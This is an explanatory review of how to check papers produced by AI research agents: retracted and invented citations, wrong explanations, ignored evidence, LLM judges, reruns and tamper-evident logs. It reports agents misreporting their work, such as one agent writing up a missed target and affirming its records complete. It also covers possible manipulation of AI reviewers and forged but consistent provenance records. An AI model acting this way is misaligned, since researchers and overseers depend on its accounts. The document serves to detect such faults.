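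AI tools with a search function can look up whether a paper has been retracted, but they often don't mention it. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine free tools on 15 retracted papers between June and September 2025. For each paper, they asked for two overviews of the topic, a summary of the paper, whether it had been retracted, and why. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five requests correctly for 8 of the 15 papers. Three tools made for researchers (SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus) didn't answer all five correctly for any paper. In the overviews, each of the nine tools included between 2 and 8 of the retracted papers without a warning.

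In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) asked three models to identify the studies behind 93 conclusions about stem cells. Each correct answer was a retracted paper. ChatGPT-4o relied on retracted papers in 74 answers and mentioned the retraction in about six in ten of those. Grok 3 relied on them in 69 answers and mentioned the retraction in fewer than half. DeepSeek used only one retracted paper, but it invented references in 82 answers. Chauhan cites this study as showing that the models used 84 of the 93 papers, but that total includes every paper used by at least one model, so it isn't the rate for any single model.

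These models are now old, and newer ones search more thoroughly. Asking a chatbot repeatedly is still no substitute for looking up whether a paper has been retracted. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* reports that the 21 chatbots in another test gave different results for identical prompts. Tay's *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)* found that some academic search tools flagged a retracted paper, others summarised it without a warning, and Scopus AI left it out without notice. Leaving it out keeps the paper from supporting a new claim, but it also hides from the user that earlier evidence for the claim was retracted.

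### From six references to one experiment

Suppose an agent's paper on text reminders says six studies show that the reminders reduce missed appointments. The reader should start by finding the record for every reference and checking that the title, authors, journal and year match. One of the six titles isn't in any database, so five remain.

A failed lookup should not count as a missing paper. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* audited language models' answers to orthodontic questions and found that counting technical failures as missing papers raised the apparent hallucination rate from 74.2% to 89.8%. Databases may also lack real books, reports and older articles, so someone should search by hand for a reference the databases don't contain before calling it invented.

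The next step is to open each paper and find the passage that supports the sentence. *From existence checking to semantic auditing* treats this as a separate check from whether the paper exists, and the counts of invented references above don't measure it. In the example, one paper tested telephone calls instead of text messages, which leaves four papers. A program or a language model can find candidate passages, but the reader should still compare the population, the treatment and the size of the effect with what the agent wrote.

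The reader then looks up the remaining papers by identifier in the Retraction Watch database or on the journals' own pages. One journal has retracted its paper because the data were unreliable, so three are left. Chauhan proposes scoring AI systems on this check:

score = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning ÷ all papers cited as support)

An agent that cites one retracted paper among 50 scores 0.98, even if its main conclusion depends on that paper. For a single result, checking whether the conclusion still holds without the retracted work is more useful than the score.

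The three papers remaining from the original six references all depend on one experiment. They are the 2015 trial, a later analysis of the same patients and an AI-written review that cites only that trial. The reader can find such overlaps by noting each study's registration number, how many people took part, and where and when the data were collected. Papers that share these details probably describe the same study.

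None of these steps will reveal evidence that the agent left out, so the reader also has to search for the claim together with terms such as "replication" and "no effect", and look in trial registries, where researchers record a trial and its main outcome measure before the trial begins. Here the reader finds one published trial with a null result and two that finished years ago with no reported results.

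Under the same assumptions, one positive and one null result multiply the odds by 16 × 0.21, or about 3.4. Six independent positive experiments would have multiplied them by nearly 17 million. The two unreported trials should lower the reader's confidence further, because researchers are less likely to write up null results.

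## Checking that the explanation follows from the evidence

An agent can measure an effect correctly and still explain it wrongly. Agents supply plausible explanations even for patterns in pure noise, so plausibility is weak evidence that an explanation is right. The error may go unnoticed until someone applies the result to a new case, because whether the effect appears there depends on the mechanism that produces it.

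### Separating two explanations

In the invented reminder study, the text message may have cut missed appointments from 20% to 14% by reminding patients or through its cancellation link. If the clinic recorded only missed appointments, both explanations fit its data equally well, and repeating the study with more patients wouldn't help. They disagree about a message without the link:

| Group | Missed if the reminder matters | Missed if the link matters |
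| --- | --- | --- |
| No message | 20% | 20% |
| Message with link | 14% | 14% |
| Message without link | 14% | 20% |

Suppose the clinic sends the message without the link to 1,000 new patients with one appointment each, and 190 of them miss it. That count is more probable if the link matters, by a factor of

(0.20 ÷ 0.14)¹⁹⁰ × (0.80 ÷ 0.86)⁸¹⁰ ≈ 10,000

A reader who started at even odds between the two should now be almost certain that the link matters. If 170 patients had missed their appointments, the factor would be only 1.8, and the most likely explanation would be that the reminder and the link both help.

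### Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism

*Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Eulig, 2026) tested whether agents correctly explain their results in a physics simulation. The simulation sends muons and electrons through ice past a light detector, and the agents had to determine whether the two particles can be distinguished by the arrival times of the light.

A muon travels in a straight line and emits light at a fixed angle, so the stretch of track whose light heads directly toward the detector produces a sharp first burst. An electron sets off a shower of particles whose light arrives over about 10 nanoseconds. A larger share of the photons (particles of light) from a muon therefore arrives within one nanosecond of the first.

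Claude Opus 4.6 did 20 runs, five with each of four sets of instructions. Eulig counted a run as "correct answer, wrong mechanism" if its result was supported by the agent's own data but its explanation contradicted those data or extended to conditions that the evidence didn't support.

| Instructions | Wrong mechanism |
| --- | --- |
| Open question | 3 of 5 |
| Same question, with five required steps that include challenging the conclusions | 0 of 5 |
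| Correct measure and its physics supplied | 0 of 5 |
| Two measures named, with partly false background | 1 of 5 |

The three agents in the first row measured the share of photons in roughly the first quarter of each event's duration. At 10 metres, the share was 92% for electrons and 69% for muons. The agents concluded that the electron's compact shower gives its light a sharper leading edge. But in the same data, 37% of the muon's photons arrived within a nanosecond of the first, compared with 17% of the electron's.

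The difference came from the number of photons. A typical electron event had 114 and a typical muon event had 14, and with more photons there is a better chance that a few arrive very late. Suppose most of the light arrives within 10 nanoseconds. If the last photon arrives after 20 nanoseconds, the first quarter lasts 5 and includes only part of that light, but if the last photon arrives after 80, the first quarter lasts 20 and includes all of it. At 25 metres, where both particles left about four photons, the shares were equal.

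All three agents saw the difference fade with distance and limited their claims to short range. None revised the explanation or calculated the one-nanosecond share that would have refuted it.

The false background in the last row was that electrons should have more early light. All five agents found the opposite and rejected the claim. One of them then chose the spread of arrival times as its measure, arguing that the muon's track spreads its light over 10 to 15 nanoseconds. But the agent's own table gave a spread at 10 metres of 6.7 nanoseconds for the muon, almost the same as the 6.5 for the electron. An agent may therefore correct an error in its instructions and still give an explanation that its own results contradict.

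Eulig also ran two Gemini models four times each and found three more cases. Two of these cases occurred with the five-step instructions, which had produced none with Claude.

Seven cases in 28 runs show that the fault exists in models from two companies, but not how common it is. For three cases in five runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 15% to 95%. The runs also cover only one physics problem, and Eulig judged them all himself. His judgment of the three open-ended runs depends on reading "leading edge" as a claim about actual time, not about a share of each event's duration.

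A firmer result is that no agent given the open question chose the one-nanosecond share as its main measure, while all five agents whose instructions specified it used it. If the instructions made no difference, that split would occur by chance once in 252 times.

### How often agents ignore evidence

A team led by N. M. Anoop Krishnan and Kevin Jablonka looked for ignored evidence on a much larger scale. Their paper, *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026), reports more than 25,000 runs with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B. The tasks came from eight areas, mostly in chemistry and materials science. Some were procedures, such as simulating a molten material, and others required inference, such as identifying the metals dissolved in a sample.

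The team put each model into two kinds of agent. One wrote out its reasoning between uses of its tools, and the other only called the tools. A language model then labelled the steps in a sample of runs, 619 according to Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*

In 68% of these runs, the agent at least once obtained evidence and then didn't use it. In 53%, it made a claim it never tested, and in 26% it changed its mind because of a contrary result. One agent proposed a molecule that should have produced a signal from six hydrogen atoms, but the measured signal came from three. The agent noted the mismatch and submitted the molecule anyway.

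The 26% is a share of all runs, including any where the first hypothesis was right and needed no revision, so agents didn't necessarily resist contrary evidence in the other 74%. Ignored evidence was most common in the procedural tasks, at 82%, compared with 60% in the tasks that required inference. Some of the unused output in a routine procedure may not have mattered.

Better scaffolding (the program and instructions around the model) helped little. The choice of agent accounted for 1.5% of the explained variation in success, and the model's reasoning ability for 41.4%. This comparison covers only two designs, and the rates of ignored evidence come only from agents that wrote out their reasoning.

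Ríos-García and colleagues also tried giving agents the opening steps of an earlier successful run. One or two steps were enough to improve results on procedural tasks. On tasks that required identifying molecules or dissolved metals, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution.

### Newer models and longer reasoning

Science News reported that agents built on reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, had not yet taken this test. Other studies suggest that reasoning helps with part of the problem. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) gave models a list of possible explanations and the information needed to calculate how probable each result was under each explanation. Recent models updated their beliefs almost exactly as Bayes' rule requires, but only with reasoning switched on.

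In most research, the agent has to work out those probabilities itself. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) had seven models experiment on simulated gene networks, each with one hidden fault. Claude Opus 4.6 restored all 20 medium-difficulty networks to health but identified the fault in only 55% of them, because changing a gene further down the chain can compensate for a fault elsewhere.

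The agents usually had the evidence they needed. Where experiments could distinguish the true fault from a rival, 91% of sessions included at least one such experiment, but the agents named the right fault in only 30% of those sessions. Gogleva and colleagues also showed the models finished records and asked which of two faults was present. The models were right 88% to 100% of the time when they were also given the results expected under each fault for every experiment, and 51% to 74% when they had to work out those results themselves.

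In *SciResearch-Eval*, Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora (2026) tested newer models on measuring a material's thermal properties. The agents heated a sample and fitted a simulator to its temperature. In some tasks the simulator left out something that physically affected the sample, such as a glued joint. For each property, the agent had to give a range that it was 95% sure contained the true value.

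When physics was missing, the models' ranges for the properties contained the true values 99% of the time for Claude Fable 5.2, 94% for GPT-6 Astra and 62% for Claude Opus 5.5. A withheld measurement always fell within the range each model predicted for it, so a correct prediction did not guarantee correct properties.

In one practice task, the material conducted heat better when hot, but the simulator assumed constant conductivity. Opus 5.5 heated the sample strongly and reported a conductivity of 1.2, with a range of 0.80 to 1.75, but the true value at room temperature was 0.70. Astra added experiments with gentle heating, where the simulator's assumption nearly holds, and reported 0.70. Opus's data were enough to get close to this value, since a straight line through its two results gives 0.71 when extended to zero heating.

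More reasoning closed most of the gap for Opus 5.5. At its second-highest reasoning setting, its ranges contained the true value 97% of the time, but it wrote about 13 times as much text. Older and open-weight models did not detectably improve at higher settings. Telling models to widen their ranges didn't help either.

An agent can also recognise a flaw in an analysis without fully accounting for it in its conclusion. *DISCERN* (Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on biological data. In 126 of the 425 cases where an agent fully recognised a flaw, its conclusion only partly took the flaw into account.

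### Testing an explanation

**Evidence that would count against the claim.** *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) suggests asking an agent to state the conditions under which its conclusion would no longer hold. The agent should do this before the deciding experiment, and should also name the best rival explanation and the result each explanation predicts. The table for the reminder study is an example.

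Without such an instruction, models tend to choose tests that fit their current guess. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models to discover a hidden rule about three numbers by proposing further examples. Suppose the rule is "increasing numbers" and the model guesses "even numbers that rise by two". Trying 8, 10, 12 can't expose the mistake because it fits both rules, but trying 1, 2, 3 refutes the guess. Instructions that encouraged counterexamples raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. Switching on reasoning also raised success, but it did not increase the share of tests that went against the guess.

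**One way to check a causal explanation is to vary the supposed cause and hold everything else fixed.** *Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 could find which variables directly affected an outcome. The model got the complete list right in 14 of 15 cases when the supplied experiments held the other variables fixed, and in 9 of 15 when they didn't.

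Changing the cause in both directions also helps. In the gene networks, agents that had both raised and lowered the activity of the true cause diagnosed it 71% of the time, compared with 4% for those that had changed it in only one direction. Part of this difference may exist because agents test a gene more thoroughly once they suspect it.

**Testing outside the range of the data.** Eulig proposes using the explanation to make a prediction about a setting that the agent didn't use to support it, for example that muons will also have the wider spread at 10 metres. If the prediction fails, a person should review the explanation. This check flagged four of his seven cases. Catching the other three required recalculating the one-nanosecond share, which is possible only if the reviewer already knows the better measure. Eulig designed both checks after classifying the runs, so they may catch fewer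 cases in new studies.

Passing the check doesn't prove that the explanation is correct. The withheld measurement in the heating study used three times the permitted power and duration, and agents with the wrong conductivity still predicted it. Gentle heating was more informative than extreme heating. The new setting should therefore be one where the rival explanation predicts a different result, even if that setting is close to the original data.

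**One check is to give a fresh reader the results without the explanation.** The reader can be a person or a model in a new session, and should get the question, the experiments and the measurements, but not the agent's conclusion. Gogleva and colleagues provide some support for this. The seven models each diagnosed between 9% and 58% of the networks that had a rival fault to rule out when they investigated themselves, and between 37% and 77% when they read a finished record for each of the same networks. But nearly all the records came from Opus 4.6, so some models may have improved because the records held better evidence than they had collected.

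The reader should also be allowed to answer that the data are inconclusive. When two faults predicted almost the same result, the models correctly called the evidence inconclusive only 30% to 53% of the time. Otherwise, they usually picked whichever prediction was numerically closer. If the reader's explanation differs from the agent's, the next experiment should test a case where the two explanations predict different results.

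## Choosing who or what does the checking

A reader can leave a check to the agent itself, an LLM judge, human reviewers, an independent rerun or, in mathematics, a proof checker. They work from different evidence and miss different faults:

| Checker | What it works from | Cost | What it tends to miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent itself | Everything in its own run | Very little | Faults that follow from its own misunderstandings |
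| LLM judge | The paper, plus any logs and code it receives | Minutes to hours of computing | Faults that leave no trace in those files |
| Human reviewers | Usually the paper, sometimes the code and data | Hours of expert time | Whatever they have no time or files to check |
| Independent rerun | The data, with the original code or a description of the method | From about a dollar to several hundred | Wrong data, an unsuitable analysis, a wrong explanation |
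| Proof checker | A proof in a formal language | Little computing, but often much work to write the proof | A formal statement that differs from the claim in the paper |

### The agent's own review

Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 randomly chosen runs from their benchmark and found lenient self-review in 58. In these runs, the agent treated a narrow check as proof that it had met a broader requirement, or accepted a result despite evidence against it. The 58 are runs with at least one such lapse, so the figure doesn't show what share of self-checks were wrong.

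Agents also carried on after recognising that they had missed a requirement. In 34 of the runs, they documented the shortfall or settled for a weaker solution. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, acknowledged that its new method had missed a target for data efficiency and did worse on all three materials used as a further test. It then wrote the paper around these results and confirmed that its experimental records were complete.

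An agent usually writes the experiment and the check from the same understanding of the task, so a misunderstanding affects both. If it reports no fault, that is therefore weak evidence that the paper is sound, while an admission can be strong evidence that the paper is flawed. Suppose an agent admits a serious fault in 40% of its flawed papers and wrongly reports one in 5% of its sound papers. An admission then multiplies the odds that the paper is flawed by 8, while a report of no fault multiplies them by only 0.63.

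### What an LLM judge needs to see

An LLM judge can read the whole record of a run in a fraction of the time the run took. In *Into the Unknown*, grading a submission took 28 minutes on average, compared with more than 14 hours for the research. But a judge that receives only the finished paper may do no better than chance.

Luo and colleagues, who had tested two automated research systems for four faults in method and reporting, also tried to detect those faults with Gemini 2.5 Flash. For each fault they assembled 200 projects, half with the fault and half without:

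| Files supplied | Faulty projects flagged | Sound projects flagged | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paper only | 47.0% | 44.3% | 51.4% |
| Paper, logs and code | 78.3% | 30.0% | 74.0% |

When the checker has only the paper, a flag multiplies the odds of a fault by 0.470 ÷ 0.443, or 1.06, so it is almost no evidence of a fault. With the logs and code, a flag multiplies the odds by 2.6. Accuracy rose most for data leakage, from 45.5% to 80.0%, because the code shows how the program splits the data.

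The model is old, and a current one would probably do better with the same files. However, Luo and colleagues planted some of the faults by hand and changed the logs to match. Faults that an agent never recorded would be harder to find.

Lee and colleagues compared their judge, GPT-6 Astra, with the scientists who had proposed the research problems. Each scientist read three AI-written follow-ups to their own paper without knowing which agent had written which. The researchers split the scientists' comments into separate criticisms and counted how many the judge's assessment matched:

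| Question to the scientist | Criticisms | Matched by the judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did the paper achieve the goal of the follow-up? | 41 | 41 |
| What are its major weaknesses? | 133 | 104 |
| Is it near the quality and impact of your original paper? | 73 | 35 |

The judge did best on the question its checklist was designed to answer. It was much less reliable on scientific quality, partly because the checklist left out a quarter of the scientists' criticisms. The comparison also starts from those criticisms, so it can't show how often the judge flags something the scientists would accept.

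### When judges disagree

The same judge can reach different verdicts on the same paper. Lee and colleagues had two judges each grade 52 submissions four times. GPT-6 Astra gave the same integrity verdict all four times for 86.5% of the submissions, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 69.2%.

The all-or-nothing rule magnifies small inconsistencies in the judge's grading. A submission has about 18 integrity criteria. If each has an independent 2% chance of changing from pass to fail when the judge repeats the grading, a paper that passed all 18 has about a 30% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁸) of failing the next time. Grading several times and taking the majority result for each criterion reduces this problem, but it doesn't correct a judge that is consistently too strict or too lenient.

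Different judges can also apply different standards. In the comparison in *Beyond fabrication*, Claude Opus 5.5 passed twice as many of the 30 submissions as GPT-6 Astra. They agreed on 22 verdicts. Of the other eight papers, Claude passed seven and GPT-6 Astra passed one.

On single integrity criteria, the judges agreed 81% of the time. They would have agreed about 70% of the time by chance, because both passed most criteria. Nobody has examined the disputed criteria by hand to find out which judge was right more often.

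GPT-6 Astra had also graded its own papers for the benchmark, where it came first. Favouritism probably doesn't explain the ranking, though it is a reasonable worry. In the sample of 30, both GPT-6 Astra and Claude, a competitor's model, found the papers by OpenAI's agents the cleanest, and GPT-6 Astra failed them on more of the integrity criteria than Claude did (3.5% against 1.3%).

Claude was most lenient towards papers by Anthropic's own agents, failing them on 8.1% of the criteria, while GPT-6 Astra failed them on 16.7%. This fits favouritism too, but the difference between companies could be due to chance. The judges also ran in different software with different access to files, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the model.

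An author may also try to influence the judge. *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (Ananya, 2026) describes AI as a possible answer to the crisis in peer review, but one with its own problems. Luo and colleagues cite evidence that people have manipulated AI reviewers, and warn that automated research systems could do the same. A good score is therefore weaker evidence if the author, human or AI, could repeatedly revise the paper and have the same judge score it again.

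### Human reviewers

Human reviewers can ask for missing files, recognise an implausible result and judge whether a question matters, but expert time is expensive. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) cites an average cost of about $365 to reproduce one study across ten leading economics journals. The American Economic Association's data editors check authors' code and data at a cost of about $750 per article.

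Brodeur and colleagues tested whether AI could help with this work. In 2024, they randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Some teams used no AI, some used ChatGPT as an assistant, and some had to work entirely through ChatGPT without reading the article, code or data themselves. Each team had seven hours to reproduce selected results from a published social science study, look for coding errors and propose further tests.

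| Team | Reproduced the results | Major errors found per team | Minor errors found per team |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human only | 94% | 1.70 | 1.00 |
| AI-assisted | 91% | 0.74 | 1.40 |
| AI-led | 37% | 0.23 | 0.69 |

Major errors were those that could affect the study's claims, such as a mistake in constructing the outcome variable. Teams without AI found more than twice as many of these as AI-assisted teams did. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the differences in minor errors could be.

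These results show that giving capable people an AI assistant can leave their success rate almost unchanged while they find fewer serious errors. The models were GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so the results don't show what AI can do now. A journal that introduces a newer assistant should measure both the success rate and the number of serious errors found.

People are inconsistent as well. When one annotator in *Beyond fabrication* relabelled 20 numbers without seeing the earlier labels, only 15 labels stayed the same. Later, a review against the written rules led that annotator to correct four other labels. In all four cases, a second annotator working independently had already chosen the corrected label. Written rules and a second reader are therefore useful for human checks too.

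### What a rerun confirms

The simplest rerun uses the original code and data. If it reproduces the reported numbers, it confirms the calculation, but the code may still calculate the wrong thing.

Brodeur and colleagues' study contains direct evidence of this. Some of the articles had coding errors that the organisers already knew about, such as wrongly merged data files or analyses that didn't match the article's description. The organisers had still reproduced the selected results from every article before the events, with only small adjustments such as changing file locations, and the faulty code had given the same numbers again.

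In the invented reminder study, a rerun would likewise repeat the mistake of treating five appointments by one patient as independent.

Writing new code from the paper's description is a stronger test, because the new program needn't repeat the old one's errors. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, had agents do this for 48 social science papers whose results other researchers had already reproduced. The agents received the data, a description of the methods and tables with the numbers removed, but not the original code or results.

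Across seven combinations of model and agent software, the new coefficients (estimated effects) had the same sign as the originals in 78% to 91% of cases. Always guessing "positive" would have been right 68% of the time. The five combinations with cost records averaged between $0.93 and $7.54 per paper.

These percentages leave out coefficients that the agents failed to produce. The best combination, GPT-5.4 with the OpenCode software, produced 81% of the coefficients in the papers, so it recovered the right sign for about 74% of all the coefficients.

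A mismatch does not show that the original paper is wrong. All 48 papers were reproducible with their own code, yet nearly a fifth of the coefficients from the best combination fell outside the original 95% confidence intervals. Kohler and colleagues used a language model to trace the causes, and the most common was that the paper described its methods incompletely or incorrectly. One paper didn't give the numeric code for Democrats in the data, and one agent assumed it was 100 when it was 200.

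Agents also produced different results from one run to the next. When two agents ran 20 of the papers three times each, the overall grades for most tables stayed close, but about half of the individual coefficients differed between runs by more than the original margin of error. A reader should therefore repeat a failed reproduction and find the line of code that causes the difference before blaming the paper.

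Replication tests the claim on new data. For the reminder study, that means sending messages to new patients, though this alone wouldn't settle why the messages work.

### What a proof checker guarantees

In a formal language such as Lean, someone writes the theorem and every step of its proof precisely enough for a program to test. The program accepts the proof only if each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and results it has already checked. If the program is sound and accepts the proof, the formal statement is true given the axioms.

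A proof checker's guarantee covers the formal statement, which may differ from the claim in the paper. For example, a checker will accept a proof that every even prime number greater than 2 is divisible by 7. The theorem is true only because no such primes exist, not because of anything about division by 7. A long definition or a contradictory set of assumptions could hide a serious mistake of this kind.

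People still have to read the definitions and the final statement, and check that the author hasn't added the conclusion as an axiom or left a step unproved. This is much less work than checking every step of a long proof.

A program can't prove most empirical claims, because their truth depends on what happened in the world. It can prove that 180 missed appointments out of 1,110 is 16.2%, or that a statistical test has a 5% false positive rate under stated assumptions. It can't prove that the clinic assigned its patients at random or that the patients existed.

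The closest mechanical checks for empirical papers test whether the reported numbers are possible. *Beyond fabrication* describes one called GRIM, which tests whether a reported average is possible for the sample size. Suppose a paper reports that 28 patients missed an average of 2.37 appointments. The total must be a whole number, but 66 missed appointments give an average of 2.36 and 67 give 2.39. At least one of the reported numbers must be wrong. A paper with invented but consistent numbers would pass.

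### Why many papers that pass are still flawed

The value of a passing verdict depends on how common flawed papers are. Suppose 84 of 100 papers are flawed, about the share that failed on integrity in *Into the Unknown*, and a checker catches 75% of flawed papers and passes 75% of sound ones. It passes 21 of the 84 flawed papers and 12 of the 16 sound ones, so 21 of the 33 papers that pass, or 64%, are flawed.

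In general,

share of passing papers that are flawed = *b* × *m* ÷ (*b* × *m* + (1 − *b*) × *s*)

where *b* is the share of papers that are flawed, *m* is the share of flawed papers that the checker misses, and *s* is the share of sound papers that it passes.

If only 10 of the 100 papers were flawed, the same checker would pass 2.5 flawed papers and 67.5 sound ones on average, so only 3.6% of the passing papers would be flawed. But it would reject 22.5 sound papers and only 7.5 flawed ones, so three quarters of its rejections would be mistakes. A journal therefore can't use a checker's accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of sound and flawed papers to decide how far to trust the checker's verdicts.

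### What a second check adds

A second checker helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. If a paper must pass two equally accurate checkers whose mistakes are independent, the second will pass a quarter of the 21 flawed papers that passed the first, and three quarters of the 12 sound ones.

Suppose instead that 14 of the 84 flawed papers have a fault that neither checker can detect, such as invented data with a complete log. Each checker misses those 14 and 10% of the other 70, so each still misses 21. But of the 21 that the first checker misses, the second can now remove at most the 7 with detectable faults.

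| Checks | Flawed papers that pass | Sound papers that pass | Flawed share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 84 | 16 | 84% |
| One | 21 | 12 | 64% |
| Two with independent mistakes | 5.25 | 9 | 37% |
| Two with a shared blind spot | 14.7 | 9 | 62% |

With the shared blind spot, the second check improves the result by only two percentage points and rejects three more sound papers. Two language models may share a blind spot even if different companies made them, because they receive the same files and may have learned from much of the same text.

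Combining different methods seems to work better. Among 35 unsupported numbers in *Beyond fabrication*, Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly accepted 11 and the provenance checker 6, but only one number got past both. If their mistakes were independent, about two would be expected to get past both, so this small sample shows no sign that they tend to miss the same errors.

When both methods had to agree, they accepted only 51 of the comparison's 94 traceable numbers. They also weren't fully independent, because Claude received only the possible matches that the provenance checker had retrieved. If the right entry was missing from that list, neither method could find it.

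### Rules for journals and archives

Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require the complete logs and code for AI-generated papers and audit them. Their results support this, since the auditor was close to useless without those files. Some economics journals already do part of this. According to Kohler and colleagues, the data editors of the *Economic Journal* verify that authors' files produce the results in the paper.

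One practical objection is that the provenance checker finished on only 102 of the 135 submissions in *Into the Unknown*. Most of the others were too large to store or took too long to process. A hospital may also be unable to publish its patients' records. In that case, a data editor could inspect them confidentially, but readers would have to trust the editor's report.

Authors could also avoid a requirement limited to AI-generated papers by not disclosing that they used an agent. Applying the requirement to all computational papers would remove the incentive to hide agent use, but it would add work for researchers who don't use agents.

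An archive can also limit submissions, as arXiv has done since 1 October 2026 by allowing each submitter two papers a month. This somewhat reduces moderators' workload, but it doesn't test whether any paper is correct. If 84% of submissions are flawed, accepting half as many at random still leaves 84% flawed. That share falls only if authors submit their better papers. The limit also delays honest researchers who have several sound results ready.

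Having people check every paper in full would be too expensive. Reproducing the 40,363 papers that arXiv received in September 2026 would cost nearly $15 million at $365 each. This estimate is rough, because many of those papers contain no data analysis and the $365 figure comes from economics. An archive could instead run automatic checks on every paper and have people examine a random sample and the papers that others rely on most.

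### Records that are consistent but false

Required logs help only if they record what happened. *XScientist* (Jixiang Luo, 2026) presents a system that stores each step of an automated study with checksums that reveal later changes. Luo made six altered copies of each of 20 real runs, for example by changing the code or a reported score. The combined checks rejected all 120 altered copies and accepted the 20 originals. Ordinary file-tracking software caught the same alterations when it had an untouched copy to compare against.

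Each check alone missed some of the alterations. Rerunning the code didn't reveal an added line that left the score unchanged, but a checksum mismatch did. Checksums didn't catch a faulty link in the record of how one experiment led to another, but a check of the record's structure did.

These tests can detect records that somebody changed without changing everything else to match. Luo points out that a person who controls the code, data, records and trust settings can build an entirely consistent false history. The checksums will match because that person can recalculate them. An outside organisation can certify that a file existed in a certain form on a certain date, but this doesn't show that its contents are true.

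If an agent invented the clinic's appointment file before the analysis began, a checker needs evidence that the agent and its operator don't control, such as the clinic's own appointment system, to expose it. An auditor could pick records at random from the agent's file and ask the clinic to confirm them. If 10% of the records are invented, a sample of 30 has about a 96% chance of including at least one invented record.
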